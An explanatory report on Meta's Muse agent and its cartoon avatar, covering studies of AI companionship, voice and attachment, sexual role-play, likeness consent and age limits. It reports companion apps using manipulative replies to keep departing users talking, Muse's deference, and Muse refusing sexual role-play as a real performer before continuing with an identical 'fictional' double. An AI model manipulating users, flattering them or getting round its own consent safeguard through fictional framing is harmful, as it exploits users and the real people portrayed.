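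Memory could strengthen the effect. If Muse asks about a job interview the caller mentioned earlier, the caller may feel that it cared enough to remember. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's calendar, preferences and past conversations would make them feel more heard than an ordinary companion app does. Muse has that access, but the paper's claim is a prediction, not a finding.

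Flattery can also make people more attached to an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train AI models to win people's approval in short, separate exchanges. A reply that praises the user tends to do well in such exchanges, whatever its long-term effect on them. Bell's review of Muse, published three weeks after the voice calls launched, reported a general view that the agent could be extremely deferential.

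People may become attached to an AI even when they know it is software. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney on "dual consciousness", their term for when a person knows that a chatbot cannot care about them but feels close to it anyway.

### Enjoyment, attachment, dependence and harm

A caller can enjoy talking to Jolly without becoming attached to it, or become attached without becoming dependent. To find out whether the calls have harmed a caller, researchers would have to determine whether that person is lonelier or more depressed than they would have been without them.

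People get attached to dogs and are often better off for it, so attachment isn't a harm in itself. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* reports that when the developer of Soulmate, a companion app, shut it down, most of the users Banks studied described the event as a death. That is strong evidence of attachment, and the grief was presumably real, but it doesn't show whether the app had made their lives better or worse before the shutdown.

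Researchers also use "dependence" more loosely than most people do. Everyone who fills in a questionnaire on emotional dependence gets a score, including people who are hardly dependent at all. A rise of a tenth of a point in a group's average does not mean that its members have become unable to live without a chatbot.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The best evidence on voice comes from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, whose findings on self-disclosure are in the last section. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and reports a separate study of ordinary ChatGPT users.

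The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They gave each person a ChatGPT account, asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid those who finished $100. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a livelier, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person a type of conversation. Some people received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished.

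Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes with standard questionnaires:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use, also from 1 to 5

By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

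The comparison between voice and text is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Phang and colleagues report that, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, both voice groups had less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than the text group. People who began with high dependence and problematic-use scores also improved more with the engaging voice than with text. However, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

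The adjustment for time is a weakness, though. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but participants then decided how long to talk, and the voice may have influenced that decision. If the engaging voice persuaded lonely people to talk for an hour a day and text did not, the voice users who spent an hour a day would include more lonely people than the text users who did. Hamada and Gu warn researchers against adjusting for anything that the treatment could have changed. They also say that a revised version of the Fang paper found no significant effect of voice or text on loneliness or socialising.

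"No significant effect" does not rule out a small one. With about 327 people using each of the three modes, a simple comparison would probably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation but could easily miss a difference half as large. More than 60% of recruits also failed to finish, and those who stayed may have been unusually tolerant of chatbots. People in the voice groups could still type, which would have made any difference between the groups even harder to detect.

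The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users also showed more dependence and problematic use. But nobody assigned them to use it more, so heavy use might have made them lonelier, lonely people might have had more reason to talk to a chatbot, or something else, such as a bad month, might have caused both.

Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common assignment was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is also the assignment most like an ordinary call to Muse. This suggests that a lively voice may encourage longer use. But the heaviest tenth was only about 98 people across nine groups, so a few enthusiasts could have determined which assignment was most common.

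After the same adjustment for time, people given personal prompts were lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were less dependent on the chatbot and had less problematic use. These differences faded among people who used it for longer.

### How people use ChatGPT's voice by choice

Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them, for signs of emotional content such as affection, loneliness and pet names.

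In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of these signs appeared between three and ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. But in the trial, where the researchers chose who spoke and who typed, the text chatbot's messages showed more emotional signs than either voice did. Much of the difference in ordinary use probably arises because people with something personal to discuss choose to say it aloud, rather than because a voice draws emotion out of them.

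A more humanlike voice did not lead to more emotional conversations either. ChatGPT's older voice mode, which read written replies aloud, triggered the software slightly more often than the newer one, which processed speech directly. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not have been used to the newer mode yet.

They then followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of the newer voice mode for up to three months. Most showed any given emotional sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A small group's use became more emotional over time, but most people's did not.

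A survey of 4,076 people found only small differences between these heavy users and a random sample of voice mode users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not, and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey may have missed some of the most devoted callers because it recruited people through an optional pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. OpenAI employees also helped run this research on their own company's product.

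A product can therefore be harmless to the typical user and still have many troubled users. If one in a hundred of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users came to use it the way those few people used ChatGPT, that would be 25,000 people, but they would barely change the average.

### What happens when a chatbot tries to be a friend

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested personality instead of voice. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an older Meta language model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", using five settings from -1 to +1, with the unaltered model at zero. At the warm end it joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experience and gradually revealed more about itself, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

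The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of these settings for four weeks. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics, and 89% finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation with the AI and answered questions again a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

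Attachment lasted better than enjoyment. People who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. They were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future, but they came to feel less understood by the AI.

Wanting something more while liking it less also occurs in addiction, so the researchers counted how many people showed this pattern and found that about 23% did. They estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The people who showed the pattern had not become addicts. The researchers sorted them by whether their weekly ratings rose or fell, so a small change in each could be enough.

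After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. This is evidence against serious harm to the average adult, and also against the idea that a friendly AI improves people's lives. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But compared with people who had only one conversation, they were no worse off, while the politics group had improved. The researchers therefore suspect that the gap reflects a missed benefit more than harm, though they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

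Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and fell at the warmest setting, which some people may have found excessive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.28, not far below the peak.

The researchers also tested memory by giving some versions of the AI access to the person's earlier chats. This made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend but mostly had no effect on attachment. Those chats added up to less than four hours, whereas Muse can read years of email and may know the names of a caller's sisters before the first call. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that memory creates attachment, but it doesn't settle the question for an agent like Muse.

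### The evidence that AI company helps

Many lonely people have no friend to call, and something that makes an evening more bearable is valuable to them even if it doesn't change their lives.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found this kind of relief in several experiments with typed conversations. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who talked to either the AI or a stranger. It did not fall reliably among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI and 46 to a stranger. Matching a stranger recruited online is also easier than matching a friend.

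In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the following days.

The relief did not clearly build up from day to day. Loneliness also declined over the week in the group that had no AI to talk to, perhaps because they felt cared for when asked about their feelings each day. Without that group, researchers could easily have attributed the whole decline to the chatbot.

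Some possible benefits are much larger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. A survey can't confirm what would have happened without the app, but if even a few of these users are right, that benefit matters more than a good deal of mild overuse.

Some evidence on voice is also encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes two studies of older people. In one, of 291 people living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In the other, a 12-week study of 50 people with chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced set of spoken routines with a voice assistant. Smart speakers have no face, so neither result depended on one.

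*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants in total and found no reliable reduction in loneliness. Their results varied so much that the combined result is compatible with either a very large benefit or a large harm.

Over longer periods, AI company may also replace human company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The association may not be causal, because people might already have been withdrawing from their friends for some other reason. But it doesn't contradict the experiments that found relief, since a chatbot can ease loneliness in the short term and still reduce time with people later. A human acquaintance may introduce a lonely person to other people, which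 a chatbot is unlikely to do.

Loneliness may make people both more likely to benefit from a sympathetic AI voice and more likely to rely on it too much. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites research that links intensive use and weak human support with lower well-being.

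### When an app doesn't want the user to leave

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model pose as a user in six popular apps, exchange four messages and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times in each app and classified the apps' replies.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively, so a companion app can evidently let people leave without manipulating them.

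The researchers then tested whether the tactics worked. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The AI gave one of six replies, after which participants were free to leave.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
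| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue, but people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

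Long calls are poor evidence that callers like Muse or are attached to it. Callers may stay on the line because it feels rude to hang up while Muse is still talking.

These were typed chats with apps that mostly sell companionship, and no published audit appears to cover Muse. A face would make such an audit harder because researchers would have to check more than the transcript. A character whose ears droop when the caller says goodbye could manipulate the caller even if its words are polite.

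### Why results for voices may not apply to faces

The 2026 studies that come closest to testing the effect of a face are short or indirect. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) compared a text website for lonely students with the same website plus an avatar, and with a robot. The study had 39 participants and three sessions within a week, and its avatar did not move. All four people who dropped out had been using text alone. This might mean that a character keeps people coming back, but four people are too few to tell.

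PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which people watched a demonstration video and imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot sitting beside them in their own room. They felt closer to it and had less desire for offline relationships. Critics of Muse's avatar would predict this result, but the participants only imagined the relationship, and people often mispredict how they would feel after a month of actual experience.

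The review of older people's use of conversational agents found hints that robots reduce loneliness somewhat more than agents without a physical body. Muse's avatar is a picture on a phone, so users can't touch it or have it in the room with them as they could a robot.

The MIT and OpenAI trial can't show whether a face makes people more attached, because adding a face to a voice changes different things from switching from text to voice. Speaking instead of typing gives people less privacy but lets them talk while cooking. Seeing an avatar requires looking at the screen, which might make the call more absorbing or might make people hang up sooner. A voice also conveys warmth mainly while the AI is talking, but a face can show interest while the caller talks, when people are most likely to notice whether anyone is listening.

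The effects may not add up, either. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, more warmth increased attachment only up to a point, so a nodding cartoon could make a slightly cold voice more appealing but put people off one that is already affectionate. Muse's users also choose their own character and voice, and people may become more attached to a character they designed than to one of the two voices that the MIT and OpenAI researchers assigned at random.

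### A trial that could isolate the face

To separate the parts of the face that might matter, researchers could randomly assign adults who have never called Muse to one of four displays for eight weeks:

- voice only
- a still picture of the character
- a character that moves only when it speaks
- a character that also reacts while the caller speaks

Everyone would have the same character, voice and memory settings, and nobody would know in advance which display they would get. If only the last group became more attached, the signs of listening would be the likely cause. A fifth group without calls would show whether any of the four displays left people better or worse off than before.

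Researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would be small for one person but important across millions of people. This estimate comes from a common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, which divides 16 by the square of the effect size. If people dropped out at the rate they did in the MIT and OpenAI trial, researchers would have to recruit more than 4,000 per group. With the completion rate that Kirk and colleagues achieved, 1,800 would be enough.

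The researchers should measure enjoyment, attachment, dependence, loneliness and contact with other people separately, before, during and after the eight weeks. They should treat time spent on calls as a result rather than adjust for it. Some people would turn off or cover the face, and the researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because whether people avoid the face is part of what they are trying to find out.

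Independent researchers could run some of this without Meta's help. Hamada and Gu have built a version of Deskmate for online experiments that randomly assigns participants to displays and hides the character during questionnaires, so that everyone sees the same screen while answering. The fourth display would need Meta's cooperation because Deskmate's characters can't react to the caller.

After the eight weeks, the researchers could switch half of the people who had a moving character to voice only, without changing anything else, including the voice and what it remembered about them. People attached mainly to the conversation would probably carry on much as before, while those who had become attached to the face would miss it.

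## When does an assistant become a companion?

An advertisement for Muse, photographed at a San Francisco railway station on 15 October 2026, showed a cartoon character writing in a notebook, with the slogan "AI that gets it done". The photograph appeared four weeks later in Cole (2026), *'Way more terrifying than I expected'*, above an account of Muse playing a sexual partner in a conversation.

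Meta markets Muse as an assistant. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* describes an agent for adults who want help with schedules, shopping and long-term plans. But, legal definitions aside, an AI system can become a companion through its design or through how people use it, and several of Muse's features could suit an assistant as well as a companion.

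| Feature | How it serves a task | How it could sustain a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| A name | The user can tell the agent apart from other software | The agent seems like a particular individual |
| A chosen personality, voice and face | Someone in a hurry can ask for brief answers in a clear voice | The user can design the character they would most like to spend time with |
| Long-term memory | Muse can turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list and remember who is coming to dinner | The user doesn't have to explain their life again in each conversation |
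| Unprompted messages | The user hears about a concert before it sells out | Somebody seems to have been thinking of them |
| Advice on personal matters | The user works out what to do | The user gets used to confiding in Muse |
| Role-play | The user practises for a job interview | Muse can act as a friend or a partner |

### Which features does an errand need?

One rough test is whether an errand would fail without the feature. Muse can book a train whether or not it has a name, but some tasks do require memory. Meta gives the example of a training plan that Muse adjusts as the user's life changes, and Muse could not do this if it forgot about a new baby or a bad knee. Memory alone is also weak evidence of companionship, since a secretary of ten years can know a great deal about an employer without being a friend.

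Most errands don't need a chosen personality either. According to Axios, users can customise how their agent communicates, which is practical for someone who wants shorter answers. About a year before Muse came out, Robert Mahari of Stanford University raised a concern about this kind of choice when he commented on Meta's earlier chatbots in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He wrote that users of AI companions can craft a perfect persona that has no needs of its own. A human friend sometimes wants to talk about their own bad day, so an assistant that never does is convenient but rather one-sided as company.

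Unprompted messages are harder to classify. The New York Times reports that if users link Ticketmaster or OpenTable, Muse can message them about a concert or restaurant table that might interest them, and book it with one click. This is still an errand, even if nobody asked for it, whereas a message asking whether they had enjoyed the concert would not be. Users can adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic.

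Before Muse existed, Mark Zuckerberg asked why Meta's chatbots couldn't use people's profile data, message them first or start video calls, according to TechSpot's 2025 coverage of a Wall Street Journal investigation. His questions show that he wanted these features for chatbots whose main job was conversation. Muse now draws on personal data from connected accounts, messages people first and offers video calls, though the user has to start the calls. These features don't prove that Meta set out to build a companion, because any agent that works unattended for hours needs a way to reach its user.

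### Advice in a "sticky situation"

When Alexandr Wang asked Muse for advice on launch day, he could have been using it as an assistant or as a companion. In the post, which Gangwar reproduces, Wang also told people that they could call Muse "whenever you need", and he praised its calm with the words "as always", which suggests that he talks to it regularly. But he didn't say what he wanted advice about, and if it was a staffing problem, Muse was doing work that executives pay consultants to do.

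Whether a caller is using Muse as an assistant or a companion depends more on what they want from the call than on its subject. A caller who asks how to word an apology to their husband, and then apologises, has used it as an assistant. If they call every evening to go over the same quarrel, with nothing left to decide, they are using it as a companion.

Meta could estimate how common each pattern is, for example by counting how often callers return to a personal subject without asking Muse to do anything about it. It does not appear to have published such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether companionship is a rare or common use of Muse.

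### Sexual role-play, and Meta's defence of it

In October, before people could call Muse, WIRED reported a kind of role-play that is hard to describe as an assistant's task. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of WIRED's coverage, describes a 12 October article in which the reporter Reece Rogers asked Muse for explicit sexual text and received it. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told WIRED that adults could choose to have such conversations and that the company would not block lawful adult behaviour.

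PCWPlus' *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*, a Hungarian article, gives more of Meta's statement. Meta said that Muse is for people aged 18 and over, that conversations take place on private virtual machines that only the users can access, and that the agent is meant to help people get things done.

Meta therefore knows that some people use Muse more for companionship than for errands, and accepts it. Accepting this use is not the same as designing Muse for it. But Meta has more control over these conversations than a notebook maker has over what its customers write, because Meta decides what Muse will write back. PCWPlus reports that OpenAI does not let its Dots have such conversations, so the technology did not force Meta to allow them.

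PCWPlus also reports that xAI's Grok steers users away from sexual subjects, which is surprising for an app that offers animated companions. An adult performer whose test of Muse appeared in November described Grok as known for sexual content. Whether Grok avoids sexual subjects may depend on which part of it people use.

There is a reasonable case for Meta's policy. Adults lawfully read and write erotic fiction, and many would object more to a company policing their private conversations than to a chatbot that joins in. Some people without partners may also find such conversations comforting. Meta has allowed something similar before. WLS-AM, a Chicago radio station, reported in 2025 that adults could still engage in romantic role-play with Meta AI after the company tightened other rules.

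Ben Winters, who works on AI and data privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, told WIRED that the policy showed Meta was being careless with its flagship product. He said it fitted the company's habit of putting addiction and heavier use ahead of safety. "Addiction" is a strong word given the mixed evidence on dependence. His point about motive is more plausible, because Meta benefits when people spend more time with Muse, although long conversations on the free tier also cost it money.

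Meta relies on the age limit, which does not protect lonely adults. In 2025, Mahari argued that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to an AI companion, and worried that policymakers would focus too much on keeping children out.

Calli Schroeder of EPIC called sexual chats with Muse a security nightmare, because someone who broke into a user's account could use them for blackmail. The danger is greater than with an ordinary chatbot because an intruder might find the chats on the same machine as the user's email and contacts, and could then threaten to send them to people the user knows. Meta's statement that only users can access their machines also overstates the protection in place in October, when only company policy still kept Meta itself out.

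### What adult creators objected to

In WIRED's second article, published on 18 October, performers who sell sexual content on the subscription site OnlyFans complained that Meta restricted their social media accounts while letting Muse have sexual conversations. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) describes repeated restrictions on the performers' Instagram accounts and their complaint of a double standard.

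Tracy Clayton, another Meta spokesperson, replied that an adult's private conversation with an AI differs from promoting a service on a social network. The distinction is real, since strangers can come across an Instagram post without looking for it. 林 also points out that Meta's rules for public posts restrict nudity in AI-generated images as well as in photographs of real people, so a user who posted sexual pictures from an AI could break the same rules as a performer.

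But Clayton's answer addresses only half the complaint. Many of these performers earn money from private messages with fans, and Meta, which controls much of their advertising, offers a substitute in Muse. Meta can have good reasons for both rules and still gain from having both.

### A performer and her "fictional" double

Vanniall, one of the performers who had spoken to WIRED, then tested whether Muse would play her. Some of her fans had told her they practised talking to her with chatbots, so she posed as a fan preparing to meet Vanniall at a convention. *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported the result on 12 November, a week after the calls launched.

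Muse agreed to play her in a friendly meeting but refused when the requests became sexual. It explained that her professional work didn't show what she would agree to in private, and wrote, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." It then continued the roleplay with a supposedly fictional character who was otherwise identical to her and who agreed to every advance.

The refusal suggests that Meta had trained or instructed Muse to recognise the problem. Calling the character fictional got around the safeguard, although it changed nothing for Vanniall. Muse had also told the supposed fan at the start of the conversation that Vanniall struggled to get AI fakes of herself taken down.

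Cole tried something similar and got a similar result. Both testers were looking for a failure, so their tests can't show how often Muse does this with ordinary users, but they do show that it was possible without much effort. Cole (2026) adds in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*, the introduction to a podcast published on 7 December, that Muse later admitted knowing it was crossing a line. The admission is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

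Vanniall worried mainly about what a fan might learn. At a real convention, a drunk fan had kept hold of her and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms until she threatened to call security. When Muse simulated such an encounter, the character neither told the fan to stop nor suggested going somewhere else. Vanniall rejected the defence that this was only fantasy, because the fan in the test had asked to learn how to talk to women.

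Using Muse to practise talking to women is the same kind of use that Meta advertises when it suggests rehearsing a job interview. A man who practises with a partner that never refuses could learn to ignore a real woman's refusal, though nobody has shown that Muse has had this effect.

### Consent from the person portrayed

Meta defended itself in October by arguing that adults may choose what they do in private. That argument has some force when the character Muse plays is invented, but it can't settle whether a user may have Muse play Vanniall, because the user can't consent on Vanniall's behalf.

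Unlike a daydream, a private chat with an AI copy of a real person comes from a company and leaves a transcript that someone could steal or pass on. A user could argue that the two are no different, since people fantasise about real people without asking them and few would want a company or a court to forbid it. Vanniall also pointed out that her schedule is public, so a fan who has spent weeks talking to an obliging copy of her would know where to find her in person.

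The objection doesn't depend on that happening. Someone can think sexual role-play with an AI is harmless and still think real people should decide whether a company's product impersonates them in such role-play.

There was no sign by 7 December that Meta had changed its policy. Cole reported that Vanniall faced more restrictions than ever on her Instagram and Facebook accounts and was still trying to get them back to normal. The restrictions followed her criticism of Meta, but this doesn't show the criticism caused them.

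### Did the talking avatar take part?

The tests that WIRED reported in October could not have involved Muse Voice, because Meta hadn't released it. Cole's report came out after the launch, but it describes typed messages and still pictures and doesn't mention a voice call or a moving avatar. One image that Vanniall supplied has 29 October in its file name, so she may have run the test before Meta launched the calls.

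None of these reports is therefore evidence about the live avatar. It is unclear whether Muse would behave the same way when speaking, because Meta may use different instructions or filters for speech.

### Meta's rules on real people's likenesses

Since Muse's avatar can look human, somebody will probably try to recreate a celebrity or a former girlfriend. Meta does not appear to have published a rule specifically about Muse avatars or voices that resemble real people.

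Meta's general terms for Muse cover some cases. Users may not create intimate images of people without their consent or violate other people's privacy or intellectual property. 林 reports that Meta last updated the terms on 8 September, two months before the calls.

A sexual picture of Vanniall would fall under the ban on intimate images, but a typed role-play or a copied voice contains no image. An avatar that looked like a former girlfriend, fully dressed and saying affectionate things, would not be an intimate image either. The privacy rule might cover all of these, depending on how Meta interprets it.

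Meta has read such rules narrowly before. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a sexualised Instagram video that a user said was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend. Meta's specialists decided to leave the video up for adults, but the Board found that it broke Meta's ban on sharing intimate images without consent. Other people could see and report that public post, but only the user is likely to see a Muse avatar, so the person it copies may never find out.

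Meta has sometimes given real people's voices extra protection. After the Wall Street Journal's 2025 investigation, the company sharply limited the use of celebrities' licensed voices in explicit spoken conversations with Meta AI, WLS-AM reported. Unlike those celebrities, a performer whose voice a user imitates without permission has no contract with Meta and has less influence over the company.

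In July 2026, before the Muse agent came out, a dispute arose over the use of people's likenesses without their permission. Muse Image, a separate tool in the Meta AI chatbot, let users tag any adult's public Instagram profile and make AI pictures based on that person's photos unless the person had opted out. The talent agency CAA said that nobody should use a person's likeness or voice without "clear, documented consent", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). SAG-AFTRA, the largest actors' union in the United States, advised its members to opt out.

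Meta withdrew the tagging feature and admitted that it had "missed the mark", according to The Next Web. But Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* reports that a related remix feature stayed on by default, and that Meta did not remove the pictures people had already made. Instagram users could at least turn off a setting, but Meta has announced no equivalent for people who don't want a stranger's Muse to have their face.

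## What are the concerns about children and teenagers?

Officially, Jolly is only for adults. Meta told WIRED in October, before voice calls launched on 5 November, that Muse is for people aged 18 and over. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published on 13 November, also describes Muse as an "18+ productivity assistant" that looks more like a customisable toy.

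The age limit was easy to miss at first because Meta's launch statement of 8 September didn't mention one. The statement did say "anyone can use it out of the box", but the rest of that sentence is about technical skill, not age. Other Meta products accept younger users. Meta's instructions for setting up an AI glasses account include entering a birthday and set the minimum age at 13 in most regions. WhatsApp, where people can also write to Muse, accepts users from 13. Having a Meta or WhatsApp account therefore doesn't show that someone is old enough for Muse.

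Meta does not appear to have published how Muse checks a new user's age, how many minors it has turned away, or whether it plans a version for teenagers. Nobody outside the company appears to have counted the minors on Muse either. Some have probably got in, as they do on almost every popular adult service, but there is no good basis for guessing whether there are hundreds or hundreds of thousands.

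### How a company can tell a child from an adult

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The weakest method is asking for a birthday, since a 15-year-old can enter an earlier year. Checking a passport or driving licence is much stronger, but some adults have neither and others won't upload one.

Software can also estimate age from a face. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs. That is accurate enough to tell a child of 10 from an adult of 30, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services that use this software will often ask anyone who looks younger than about 25 for further proof of age.

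Meta has long relied on a fourth method, inferring age from behaviour. In 2021 it said its software looked at birthday messages, among other things, because a post wishing someone a happy 14th birthday is fairly good evidence that an adult birth date on their account is false. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reported on 1 September that under a legal settlement about its social networks, Meta would depend on this general kind of AI to identify children.

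Muse could in principle be unusually good at identifying minors because it may have access to a user's email and calendar. A calendar full of algebra lessons suggests a teenager, though it could also belong to a maths teacher. But searching inboxes for signs that a user is a child would also mean reading adults' private messages for a purpose they didn't request.

Privacy advocates object to age checks for similar reasons. Ortutay cites digital rights groups who warn that the information collected could be "leaked, hacked, or misused", and Varghese, in *Meta’s child-safety deal exposes a privacy problem*, argues that every account holder may have to surrender more personal data. Handing over another document is a much bigger disclosure for someone who uses Muse only to plan dinners than for someone who has already connected their inbox to it.

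The Japan Times' *Kids will be kids* (2026) argues that safeguards work only as well as the company identifies age, and that young people repeatedly find ways around them. A mistake about age could be worse on Muse than on Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would apply limits modelled on PG-13 films to teenagers' AI chats, but an underage user who passes for an adult on Muse gets an agent that Meta has set up for adults. In October, that agent would write explicit sexual text on request. Muse has no teen version, so Meta has no milder setting for users whose age is uncertain.

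### The minimum age for other AI products

Muse's age limit is stricter than ChatGPT's but typical of agents that spend money. The table lists the rules for Gemini, Claude, Grok and Replika as of the end of 2025.

| Product | Minimum age | Arrangements for younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 18 | None announced |
| OpenAI's Dots | 18 at launch | None announced |
| ChatGPT | 13 | A separate experience for under-18s, with parental controls |
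| Gemini | 13 in the United States | Parents can allow younger children to use it through supervised accounts |
| Claude | 18 | None |
| Grok | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | None below 13 |
| Replika | 18 | None |
| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chat | Teenagers can use some of its other features |

Companies that keep teenagers out of their agents still let them use chatbots, so a teenager who wants to talk to an AI can open ChatGPT's voice mode instead of lying to Meta about their age. Muse's attraction for teenagers would have to be its character, the errands it runs or the fact that it is for adults.

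Cartoon AI for teenagers isn't new either. Fortune (2023) reported that Snapchat, which accepts users from age 13, gave all its users a chatbot with a cartoon appearance called My AI. That year, parents and therapists also raised questions about Meta's celebrity characters. Meta said it would alert parents the first time their teenager talked to one, which implies it expected teenagers to use them. It doesn't say it will send such alerts for Muse.

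### The objection to Jolly

The children's advocacy group Fairplay criticised OpenAI and Meta on 30 September for using what it called kids' mascots for AI agents. Nobody could talk to Jolly aloud until five weeks later, so the criticism concerned the character's appearance and promotion.

Fairplay had made a similar argument the previous December, when Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video app. In *Disney betrays kids with OpenAI deal, child advocacy group says* (2025), it complained that OpenAI claimed to keep children off Sora while using characters that would draw them to it. The case against Jolly is weaker in one respect, because Jolly was unknown before September, while children already loved Mickey Mouse.

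Meta has since worked hard to change that. InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a life-size Jolly danced with people at the Connect conference and that the character now appears on billboards and in television advertisements. Children see billboards, but the advertisements themselves seem to be about adult life. In online versions, Jolly wears a headband to help with a workout, or headphones while shopping. The A.V. Club also found Meta's employees posting suggestive memes, which makes it hard to believe that the staff had children in mind.

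A company can attract children without meaning to. Lee quotes the Wall Street Journal comparing the new mascots to the Jolly Green Giant, who could "get kids to eat their vegetables". The comparison was a joke about winning over adult sceptics, but advertisers have long believed, with good reason, that characters persuade children.

A closer precedent is Joe Camel, the cartoon that advertised Camel cigarettes in the United States until 1997. Shops could not legally sell cigarettes to children, but many young children recognized him. *Brand logo recognition by children aged 3 to 6 years* (Fischer et al., 1991) tested whether 229 children could match logos to products. Among the six-year-olds, 91% matched Joe Camel to a cigarette, about as many as matched Mickey Mouse to the Disney Channel.

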